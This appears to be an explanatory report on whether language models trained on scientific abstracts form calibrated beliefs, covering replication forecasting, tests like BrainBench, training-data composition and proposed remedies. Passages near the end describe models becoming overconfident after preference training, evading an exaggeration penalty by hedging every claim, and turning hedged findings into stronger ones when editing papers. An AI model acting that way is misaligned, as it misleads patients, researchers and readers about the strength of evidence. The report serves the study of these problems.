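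Using only trials with recently posted results didn't solve the problem. The models still named 36% to 66% of the trials whose results had appeared since the start of 2025. Investigators often post results long after a trial ends, so the relevant date is when anyone could first have known the outcome.

A test question can contain information that reveals its answer. A trial's registry entry first shows how many patients the investigators plan to enrol, and later how many they enrolled. Stopped trials had typically enrolled about half as many patients as planned, so the ratio of actual to planned enrolment predicted completion better than a conventional statistical model that used the whole entry. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, keeps every version of an entry, so testers can use a version from before the outcome was known.

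Replication projects provide answers for many claims at once. The largest recent one is SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes SCORE's attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from 164 papers. Of the papers, 49.3% replicated by the usual standard, which is a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

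The replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions of success, so a model that predicts 50% could look calibrated, overconfident or underconfident depending on the definition. A replication may also fail because circumstances have changed. For example, researchers repeating a 2009 study that used President Obama as an example would have to choose between Obama and the current president. A tester should choose one definition of success in advance and state it in the question.

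Systematic reviews are less affected by chance than single studies, but their abstracts can also contain spin, so a tester should use the pooled numbers rather than the review's abstract. If a review includes the trial whose abstract the model read, the tester should also recalculate the result without that trial, so that the trial's abstract isn't partly checked against its own data.

### Can models predict which findings will replicate?

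People can do this fairly well. In the SCORE programme, two groups of human forecasters were right about 76% and 78% of the time, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Each figure comes from the group's best-performing measure, so both may slightly overstate the forecasters' accuracy.

The programme's three automated systems did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that they were modestly calibrated to the human expert judgements they were designed to predict, but could not tell replicable claims from the rest. A system can therefore learn to match experts' confidence without learning what makes their judgements accurate.

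The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) invited teams to try again to predict replication, using any automated method, including language models. For each claim, a team received details of the article, the finding and key statistics such as the P value, and gave a probability that the finding would replicate. The replication results were not yet public.

| Round | Claims | Teams that beat a constant 50% | Replication rate, top fifth of ratings | Replication rate, bottom fifth |
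|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 percentage points higher than the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The organizers' preprint, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 between the first two rounds. After the first round, teams could train their systems on its results, which may explain much of the improvement. The reported results include only each team's best set of predictions, so in every round they are somewhat better than those of a typical entry.

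In the third round, the systems could still separate stronger claims from weaker ones, but the claims they rated highest replicated much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had become used to the earlier rounds' replication rates of 52% and 55%, whereas the new claims, which came from research on health behaviour, replicated only 46% of the time. With 41 claims, chance could account for some of the decline. Still, a model calibrated on one field's literature may be overconfident in another where fewer findings replicate.

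The Center for Open Science has set a Brier score below 0.20 as the level at which automated predictions might be useful. With a replication rate near 50%, a system that gives every prediction 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time would score 0.16.

Combining people and software may help. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, set up markets in which people and trading programs bought and sold bets on whether a finding would replicate, so that the price served as a probability. The programs were trained on 402 earlier replications, and the markets were tested on 30 findings whose replication results were still unpublished. Mixed markets generally did as well as or better than markets of programs alone, except in marketing and education. With only five findings per field, those exceptions may be due to chance.

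### Can models predict the results of new studies?

The most encouraging evidence on calibration comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the plans researchers had registered before their studies, and compared the models' forecasts with results that became public after each model's training data ended. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of which reported randomized experiments.

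The models gave a range for each effect that should contain the reported result 80% of the time. For five of the models, the ranges contained the result 74.7% to 82.9% of the time. The exception was GPT-5.1, the model with the oldest training data, at 65.3%.

A forecaster could achieve 80% without knowing anything by giving very wide ranges most of the time. Vivalt's other results make it unlikely that the models did this. The models tended to give wider ranges when their errors were larger, so their ranges partly reflected how hard each result was to predict. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts also missed by 0.098 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.122 for a baseline that predicted the average effect in the other papers (a standard deviation measures how much people differ on the outcome).

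Vivalt took more care than most to exclude memorized results, searching for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news stories and prompting the models for any results they had memorized. The prompts produced none for the papers in the study, but did produce some for papers that Vivalt had already excluded because their findings had appeared earlier. The sample favours studies with detailed plans, whose results may be easier to predict.

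Sehwag and colleagues found the opposite in the natural sciences. They used 405 questions about the outcomes of physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. But the experts were better at judging which of their answers were right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were.

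Newer models might do better, but model age is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the models Vivalt found to be calibrated included Claude Opus 4.6. The kind of question probably matters more. Many effects in economics are small, so a forecaster can do fairly well by predicting an effect near zero with a sensible margin of error. A chemistry experiment may have many possible outcomes, and a free-form answer has to get several details right.

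Predictions can correlate strongly with real results without being calibrated. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the actual effects in 70 survey experiments. The correlation would have been the same if every prediction had been twice as large.

### What BrainBench rewards

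BrainBench, a well-known test, measures how well a model predicts the results reported in published abstracts. For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues took abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and made a second version of each with a changed result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases". When asked to pick the original, models were right 81.4% of the time on average and neuroscientists 63.4%.

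The researchers measured each version's perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the words in a text. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, rather than having the model answer a question. If a model gave each successive word a one-in-four chance, for example, the perplexity would be 4.

The models seem to have predicted the results rather than remembered them. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts, and a small model they trained without any of the test items also beat the experts. The models did much worse when given only the changed sentences, so they were also using the background and methods.

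But the test always counts the published abstract as correct. If the original finding was a fluke and the altered version happens to be true, a model that picks the true version loses a point. A similar test of medical abstracts would also penalize a model for picking an altered version that reported the result plainly over a published one that spun it, so a model that had learned exactly how authors spin their results would score very well.

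Luo and colleagues call the models calibrated because the models were right more often when the two versions differed more in perplexity. This property is useful but weaker than calibration in the usual sense. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time when claiming 90% confidence, and 70% of the time when claiming 99%, is more accurate when more confident but still badly overconfident. The experts in the study by Sehwag and colleagues were also calibrated only in this weaker sense, since they rated how predictable an outcome was instead of giving a probability of being right.

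*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench. This suggests that a high score can come from general pattern learning, which would pick up habits of reporting as readily as facts about the brain. The models may still know some neuroscience, since reversed text contains the same facts.

### A test of beliefs formed from abstracts

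A direct test could use pairs of trials that test the same treatment on the same primary outcome. The earlier trial in each pair has a published abstract. The later one is larger and supplies the answer. Its results come out after the model's training data ends, so the model can't have memorized them, though it may have memorized the earlier trial.

A first version of the test could use 150 pairs of earlier and later trials, in three groups of 50. The earlier trial would have a significant primary outcome in the first group, a nonsignificant one with a spun abstract in the second, and a nonsignificant one reported plainly in the third. Human coders would classify the abstracts without knowing the later results. The main difficulty would be finding enough pairs. Testers could include older models with known training dates, because several years of later trials are available for them.

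**Conditions.** Each model would answer in separate conversations with different amounts of text.

| Condition | What the model receives | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| No text | The designs of both trials, without results | What the model already believes about the treatment |
| Abstract | The designs and the earlier trial's abstract | How far the abstract changes that belief |
| Full text | The designs and the whole earlier paper | Whether the omitted results correct it |

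The main question would be "What is the probability that the later trial found a significant benefit on its primary outcome?" This has a definite answer, unlike "Does the treatment work?" In a separate conversation, the tester would ask for the probability that the trial did not find such a benefit, to check that the two answers add up to about 100%. The tester would also ask whether the earlier trial met its primary outcome, and whether a hospital should adopt the treatment now or wait. The answer about the hospital would show whether the model's advice is consistent with the probability it gave.

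The assumptions used for the 1,000 treatments let us roughly estimate how often the later trial should succeed. If the earlier trial was significant, the rate should be about 76%, which is less than 94% because even a trial of an effective treatment fails one time in five. If the earlier trial was nonsignificant, the rate should be about 18%, whether or not the abstract was spun. A model that treated spun abstracts as reports of significant results would instead give them a probability near 76%. Fifty spun abstracts would be enough to detect an error that large, since the margin of error on the true success rate would be about 11 percentage points. A detailed calibration curve would need many more pairs of trials.

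Testers would calculate the Brier score and its parts for each condition and compare them with two baselines, one that gives every trial the same probability and one that uses a formula based only on the earlier trial's P value and size. If a model given the whole paper scores no better than the formula, it has gained little from the text. A model that discounted every abstract would score well on the spun ones but worse on the 50 successful trials. Before drawing a calibration curve, testers would have to weight the three groups by how common they are in the literature.

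Testers would ask each model for the later trial's registry number and result, and remove any pair it could identify. They would use the registry entry from before the result was known, and search for earlier announcements of the result at conferences or in press releases. They would also repeat each question several times, because a fifth of DeepSeek's forecasts in Fezzi's repeated runs jumped between 0 and 100.

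Comparing models with different training dates is another way to test for memorization. If a newer model's lead over an older one came from memorized results, the lead should be largest on trials that only the newer model could have seen. Fezzi found the opposite when comparing Claude Opus 5.5 with GPT-5.5, which suggests that memorization didn't explain Claude's lead. However, the comparison included only nine stopped trials that neither model could have seen.

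Spun and plainly reported trials may also differ in more than wording. If authors spin near misses more often than clear failures, treatments with spun trials will succeed more often in later trials, and a model would be right to rate them higher. Testers should therefore match the two groups on effect size and confidence interval width. Researchers also tend to repeat trials of treatments that look promising, so success rates in the test would probably be higher than for treatments in general.

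## How could a model trained largely on abstracts learn calibrated beliefs?

Open training collections contain far more text from full papers than from abstracts, but for many studies they include only the abstract. Learning to predict this text teaches a model how researchers word their claims and which claims they repeat. The model learns which claims hold up only indirectly, from later reviews, critiques and failed replications. Developers could strengthen that signal in several ways, but most of the proposed methods have not been tested on real scientific claims.

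### Are training collections mostly abstracts?

Models often train on more abstracts than full texts, but most of the words come from the full texts. *Mining for Species, Locations, Habitats, and Ecosystems from Scientific Papers* (2025) gives a small example. It looked up 49,438 papers on invasive species in a search engine's database and found 12,636. For 9,802 of these (78%), the database had only the abstract. But abstracts averaged 235 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) and full texts averaged 7,667, so the 2,834 full texts supplied about 88% of the text.

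In *SciTBERT*, Gebhart and Funk (2026) trained small language models on text from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. The bodies of the full papers came to about 74.2 billion tokens and the abstracts to 9.4 billion, a ratio of about eight to one. Developers choose how often to draw on each source, and Gebhart and Funk used abstracts more than in proportion to their length. Their 2025 model processed 24.8 billion tokens of full papers and 6.2 billion of abstracts, a ratio of four to one. Their 2013 model went through the available abstracts more than three times and the full papers about once.

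Ai2 has moved towards training its models on full papers. It used to train them on peS2o, a collection of about 40 million papers, according to *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), some in full and some with only a title and abstract. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a newer model with public training data, Ai2 replaced peS2o with text from 84 million academic PDFs. These supply 805 billion tokens, or 13.6% of the main training mix, and average about 9,600 tokens each, so most can't be abstracts. Other developers also use the mix, for example in *SwaFlow* (2026).

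Paywalls and licences still limit what these collections contain. Ai2's crawler did not bypass paywalls. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of freely reusable text, includes the abstract of every paper on arXiv, a large public archive, but the full text only of those with an open licence. A model may learn about a paywalled trial report only from its abstract and from what other people wrote about it.

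Web pages make up another 76% of Olmo 3's training mix. They could include abstracts, press releases and news stories about research, but nobody knows how many because Ai2 sorted the pages by topic, not format.

Word counts may also understate the influence of abstracts, because a long paper doesn't repeat its main finding in every paragraph. If each abstract stated the finding once and each full text stated it three more times, abstracts in the invasive-species collection would supply 12,636 of the 21,138 statements of main findings, or 60%, despite making up 12% of the text.

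OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish comparable breakdowns of their current models' training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies have licensed paywalled papers or rely heavily on abstracts. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, the study of 250 cancer trials with reversed results, tested models from all three companies and could say only that public titles and abstracts were "plausibly included" in the training data.

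### What predicting text teaches

During pretraining, a model can better predict the end of a trial abstract if it has learned that authors like the phrase "well tolerated" and often turn to a secondary outcome after a disappointing primary one. Whether the drug works matters to that prediction only as far as it affects what people write.

A model can therefore get better at predicting papers without knowing more about the world. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that BrainGPT, a model specialized in neuroscience, scored 86% on BrainBench, about five points more than general models. The extra points could reflect knowledge of the brain, knowledge of what neuroscience journals publish, or both.

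Text prediction may filter out some kinds of error but not others. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov compared the probability each model assigned to the correct solution with the total it assigned to all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would assign half of this combined probability to the correct solution.

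When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 59% of pairs. When every error followed the same false rule, it did so in about 49%, so it had no preference for the truth. Results were similar for models with up to 3 billion parameters, at about 55% to 57% for random errors and 50% for consistent ones. The model favored the false solution more often as the false rule became more common. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

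A mistyped survival rate, like the one Pitkin and colleagues found, resembles a random error. Spin is more like a consistent error, because it nearly always favours the treatment. If the comparison holds, more data would help a model ignore typing errors but wouldn't remove spin. The comparison may not hold, because Krestnikov tested tiny models on artificial problems. The correct solution also had an edge (56%) over one type of consistent error, which changed only a single step of the calculation, and Krestnikov can't explain why.

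Developers already remove some repetition. Ai2 searched the web pages used to train Olmo 3 for passages of 500 bytes or more that occurred several times, and removed most of the extra copies. A typical abstract is about three times that long, so this should catch many word-for-word copies. It wouldn't catch a press release, a news story and a review that each reword the same claim, even if all three are based on one trial.

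### How a model could still learn to discount abstracts

Scientific text also records what happened to earlier claims. Suppose a review begins, "Early trials of this drug were promising, but". A model will predict the next words better if it has learned what the later trials found. Training on critiques, failed replications, retraction notices and guidelines that drop a treatment also favors connecting an old claim with what happened to it. In Krestnikov's main experiments, by contrast, nothing marked either solution as wrong.

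Many claims never receive a critique, though, and texts that repeat a popular claim may far outnumber those that correct it. Corrections also come late, and a model can't have learned about a replication published after its training data ended.

The numbers in an abstract are available as soon as it is published. The fulvestrant abstract describes the drug as "at least as effective", but gives a confidence interval that contains 1. A model could learn from thousands of pairs of early and late trials that later trials often fail to confirm small studies with P values just under 0.05, and apply that pattern to a trial that nobody has repeated.

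An author's wording may help too. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, in *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science*, analysed papers whose findings were tested in 299 replications. A paper's language predicted whether its finding would replicate, even after the researchers accounted for the study's design, its results and details about its authors. A model trained on text could in principle learn the same cues, but pretraining does little to connect them with truth unless the text also includes the replication outcomes.

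### Remembered studies and supplied text

A model can answer a question about a trial from the text in front of it or from what it learned in training. In the study that reversed the results in cancer trial abstracts, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always followed the altered abstracts. The researchers also tested the models with text removed.

| What the model received | Correct about whether the trial met its primary outcome |
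|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96–97% |
| Title only | 79–88% |
| Digital identifier (DOI) only | 63–67% |
| "Success" for every trial, as a baseline | 58.4% |

The title-only results suggest that the models remembered some trials. Few titles revealed the outcome, since only 13 of the 250 needed changes when the researchers reversed the results. A model that got those 13 right and guessed "success" for all the others would be correct at most 64% of the time. But a title names the disease and the treatment, which might let a model guess well about a trial it had never encountered.

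A DOI identifies a paper but contains almost no information about its results. Given the DOI, only GPT-5.2 clearly beat the 58.4% baseline, since the confidence intervals for the other two models include that figure. GPT-5.2 may have used the part of the DOI that identifies the publisher, because some journals publish more successful trials than others.

Memory interfered a little when the researchers added the real DOI to an altered abstract. Among trials that the altered text presented as successes, Gemini identified 92% with the DOI and 96% without it, while Claude identified 90% with it and 92% without. GPT-5.2 stayed at 99%. Memory might have more influence when the text is vague or contradictory, as spun abstracts often are.

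A model would sometimes answer better if it relied more on what it learned in training, for example when a user pastes in an old abstract about a treatment that later trials showed to be useless. A calibrated model would combine the abstract with what it learned in training and explain that the two disagree.

Models also have to choose when the texts they are given contradict one another. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organizations. The models generally preferred facts attributed to a government or newspaper over those from individuals or social media users, and favored newspapers with a larger circulation. But repeating a fact from a less preferred source could reverse the preference. If models treat research the same way, a search that returns an abstract, a press release and two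 news stories about one trial could make the trial's claim look better supported than it is.

### Which remedies have evidence from scientific claims?

Training on known outcomes is the only remedy that has improved predictions about real findings, though other changes may explain part of the gain. The table shows the closest evidence for each remedy.

| Remedy | Closest evidence | Scientific claims? |
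|---|---|---|
| Reward accurate probabilities | Forecasts improved after teams could train on replication results | Yes |
| Add full papers | Developers have trained models on millions, without measuring calibration | Not yet as a test of beliefs |
| Label sources by reliability | Models absorbed more from a tag that had proved reliable | No, statements about famous people |
| Link papers to registrations, replications and retractions | Indirect evidence from the replication forecasts | Partly |
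| Train on spun and neutral pairs | Prompts reduced the effect of spin, and training reduced the effect of repetition | Prompts yes, training no |

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

A developer could ask a model how likely each claim is to be true and use the Brier score as the penalty during training. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true and the model states a probability of q, the average penalty is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². This equals (q − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest when q is 0.7. The average penalty would be 0.30 for stating 100% and 0.25 for stating 50%. Statisticians call such a score proper because stating the true probability always gives the lowest average penalty. A reward for choosing the right side isn't proper in this sense, since the model gets the same reward for 70% confidence as for 100%.

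In the replication forecasting challenge, forecasts improved once teams could train on the first round's results, which suggests that models can learn from outcomes. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, about half of the first-round claims replicated regardless of the probability the systems gave them, while in the second round the replication rate rose with the stated probability.

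The improved forecasts were still too extreme. Claims with the lowest ratings replicated more often than predicted, and those with the highest ratings replicated less often. Ratings centred on 0.5 for claims that failed to replicate and were only slightly higher, at about 0.6, for those that succeeded. The teams also changed in other ways between rounds and weren't required to use a proper score in training, so the challenge doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

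Developers should also reward a model for agreeing with outcomes rather than with experts' opinions, since the systems that Rajtmajer and colleagues built to match experts couldn't pick out the replicable claims.

The main obstacle is a shortage of replication outcomes to train on. The three rounds of the challenge covered 303 completed replications, whereas Olmo 3's training mix contains 84 million academic documents. A model trained on a few hundred outcomes may learn little more than the typical replication rate in a few fields, which would explain why the third round's health claims proved difficult.

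Language models could help produce more outcomes. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had models reanalyse the data behind 180 published studies and compared the results with the original findings. They regard this as a scalable way to screen studies, but not as a substitute for expert judgement. Reanalysis also tests less than replication does, because a chance finding will reappear whenever someone correctly analyses the same sample, and detecting it requires new data.

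*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) uses models as simulated participants in experiments. This is cheap but risks being circular, because a model trained on papers about a famous effect may reproduce the behaviour they describe. A developer who treated that behaviour as proof of the effect would be training the next model on the previous model's beliefs.

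For medicine, trial registries are a better source than replications because they offer many more results. A developer could train a model to predict the results of later trials from earlier abstracts, and score its answers against the registry. But the reward would apply directly only to the probabilities it states, so the model could learn to give good probabilities and still write overconfident prose.

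### Adding full papers

Full papers give a model the outcomes and limitations that abstracts leave out. Developers already train models on many full papers. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) turned 1.8 million arXiv papers into reconstructions of how someone might have written them, and trained models on the results. This may help a model write papers, but a model that learns how authors write will also learn how they present weak results. ArXiv papers are also mostly about physics, mathematics and computing, so they add few clinical trials.

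Spin is about as common in main texts as in abstracts, so any benefit from training on full papers would have to come from their results sections. Filtering may remove some of those results. Ai2 dropped PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. Few ordinary papers would exceed those limits, but a supplement that lists every outcome of a trial might.

Full papers can even teach spin if developers use them to train summarizers. The data set in *Less is More* (2026) pairs the main text of each biomedical article with its abstract and treats the abstract as the correct summary. Abstracts of trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome often contain spin, so training on those pairs would often teach a model to turn a disappointing result into a favourable summary. Developers could avoid much of this by checking each abstract's conclusion against the trial's registered primary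 outcome and leaving out the mismatches.

A fair test would be to train two models on the same studies, one on the abstracts and one on the full papers, and compare the probabilities they assign to the results of later trials. Both models would need the same total amount of text, or the second might do better just because it had more training.

### Labelling sources by reliability

Developers could label claims in the training data by source, such as a large randomized trial, a press release or a paper that failed to replicate. The model might then learn more from the reliable sources. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) showed that this can happen in an artificial setting.

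Researchers gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about each alias. Every statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements with both tags, but without questions and answers. In tests, the model had absorbed more of the new statements with the first tag, even though nobody had told it which tag was reliable.

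The effect was small, but it grew with the size of the model and the reliability of the tag. Puzzlingly, when the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better with a new tag than with the reliable one.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that making training documents look credible had almost no effect on how well models absorbed false facts from them. Models absorbed the facts equally well whether the invented documents named respected people and institutions, fictional ones, or none. It helped much more if the documents agreed with one another and stated the false fact directly. When everyday language replaced technical language, models absorbed the facts less well on some tests, but the change also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

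The two experiments are compatible. Krasheninnikov's tags had a record of being right or wrong, but the impressive name in the other experiment had no record the model could learn from. If this explanation is right, writing "randomized trial" above an abstract would do little by itself. The model would also need many examples in which claims with that label held up better than claims without it.

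The finding about consistency is worrying for science because a set of papers that make the same exaggerated claim in clear, direct language has the features that helped models learn the false facts.

Developers already label text by quality, but not by how well its evidence supports its claims. Ai2 trained its quality filter for web pages to recognize text like chatbot conversations and simple explanations, and used more of the text that scored well. A clear press release might well score higher than a careful discussion of a trial's weaknesses. Labels based on a journal's prestige or a paper's citation count would be easy to add, but they could teach a model to trust famous papers instead of sound ones.

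### Linking claims to their later history

Developers could put an abstract in the same training document as the trial's registration, its posted results, and any replication or retraction. A model would then be trained on "the drug was at least as effective" together with the planned outcome and the actual result. In ordinary pretraining, these texts are usually in separate documents, and the model has to infer that they concern the same study.

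Models can make such connections, as they did with Krasheninnikov's aliases, but they learned little when an alias came after the person's name instead of before it. This fits other evidence that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". A correction may therefore need to state the claim first, as a user's question would. A retraction notice that begins with a journal reference might do little to change a model's answer when someone asks whether the drug works.

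Coverage is the bigger problem, because most findings have no replication study and few studies outside medicine are registered. If the training data includes linked records only for famous failures, a model could learn that a paper without a correction is reliable, even though nobody has checked most such papers.

Gebhart and Funk's approach could show whether corrections lower models' confidence in a claim. They trained a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, using only text available by that year. Their models are small and represent documents as numbers rather than answering questions, but someone could train a series of chatbots in the same way. If confidence in a claim falls in the chatbots trained after a failed replication appeared, the correction had an effect. If confidence stays the same for several years, linked records might help it fall sooner.

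### Training on spun and neutral pairs

A developer could train a model to give the same rating to two abstracts that report the same results, one spun and one neutral. Warnings in the prompt have already narrowed the gap in ratings within such pairs, and training might make the model rate them more evenly by default.

Schuster and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrower task) to ignore how often a fact was repeated. This cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while the models kept at least 72.5% of their original preferences between sources. The fine-tuning also worked for types of source that weren't in the training data. So training can make a model less sensitive to one irrelevant feature without destroying its other judgements, at least for simple facts about fictional people and places.

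Spin is harder to isolate than repetition, because authors can introduce it by emphasizing a subgroup, dropping an outcome or changing a verb. Boutron's 30 pairs of abstracts are too few for training, and GPT-4o's rewrites may retain some spin. A model could also learn to distrust enthusiastic adjectives, which would make it less easily misled by clumsy spin but not by a quiet change of primary outcome.

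Equal ratings aren't enough either. The training set would need successful trials, so that the model doesn't learn to rate every treatment low, and neutral versions that describe a trial as inconclusive. Each rating would also need a target based on the results.

### What preference training does to confidence

Preference training can worsen a model's calibration. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions were well calibrated before this training and noticeably less so afterwards.

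Even a mild preference for confident answers among raters can make a model use a confident style much more often. Suppose that raters can't tell which of two answers is right, but choose the more confident one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In a standard formula for preference training, the optimal model's odds of using the confident style are its original odds multiplied by 1.5 raised to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a model that used the confident style half the time would end up using it 98% of the time. Real training often stops before this point, and developers also reward other qualities, so the actual shift could be much smaller.

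Raters may well have this preference when judging research summaries, since readers in DeJesus's experiments considered findings more important when the summary was generic. A rater who compares two summaries without seeing the paper can't tell that the more impressive one is missing a qualification.

After such training, some models rarely choose "Can't be answered", even when nothing in the prompt could settle the question. Schuster and colleagues gave their 13 models this option for questions about two conflicting facts with no source for either, and at least six gave it a probability below 3%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59%, so later training doesn't always produce overconfidence. The experiment didn't test the same models before that training, so it can't show what caused the difference.

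Developers could give raters the full results and ask them to mark down answers that are more certain than the results support. They could also measure a model's probabilities for scientific claims before and after preference training, and change the training if calibration gets worse.

### Hedging everything

If developers penalize only exaggeration, a model can avoid the penalty by adding "may" to every sentence. It would then describe statins and an untested supplement the same way. A patient could reasonably conclude that doctors are unsure about both.

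A proper score penalizes excessive caution. If 98 of 100 well-established claims are true, a model that gives each one a 98% probability has an average Brier score of about 0.02. A model that gives each one 70% scores 0.098, which is five times as bad. Measures that count only overstated claims would rate the second model as equal or better.

Developers need well-supported findings in both the training data and the tests. They should also check whether the model's wording varies with the strength of the evidence. If a model writes "the evidence suggests" about everything from smoking and lung cancer to one small trial, readers can't use the phrase to judge how strong the evidence is.

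Stating the specific uncertainty often helps. "Many trials show that statins reduce heart attacks, but the benefit is small for people at low risk" is more useful than "statins may reduce heart attacks", because readers learn that the effect is settled but its size depends on their own risk.

### When models write the abstracts

Researchers now use language models to write and polish papers, and developers will train later models on the results. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared 37,760 papers on language technology from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Plain words such as "use" and "good" became less common, while "utilize" and "comprehensive" became more common. Miletić and Falk also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers and found similar changes. In a pilot study, 20 experts rated the improved passages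 as easier to understand and more exciting.

Miletić and Falk studied style and did not check whether the claims became broader or more certain. Other experiments suggest that they might, since models often make findings sound more certain when paraphrasing. An author who asks only for smoother prose may not notice that "was associated with" has become "reduces".

Abstracts written or edited by models could quickly affect training data. Gebhart and Funk's token counts imply that abstracts from 2023 to 2025 make up 36% of the text in their collection of abstracts from 2000 onwards. Nobody knows how much of that recent text models wrote or edited. If models strengthen claims, and later models learn from the stronger versions, the exaggeration could build up. It might instead level off, because most of the change came in the first round when models repeatedly paraphrased scientific findings,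 and because authors can reject edits that go too far.

Editing papers with language models could also remove clues about which findings will replicate. The wording of a social science paper currently helps predict this, perhaps because researchers write differently when their evidence is weak. If a single model rewrites strong and weak papers in the same confident style, that difference may disappear, and readers and later models would have to rely more on the numbers.

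The same tools could make abstracts more accurate. Before publication, a journal could give a model the registered primary outcome and the full results, and have it flag any conclusion in the abstract that they don't support. The model would have the results that the abstract omits, and the authors could correct the text before it was used to train a model.
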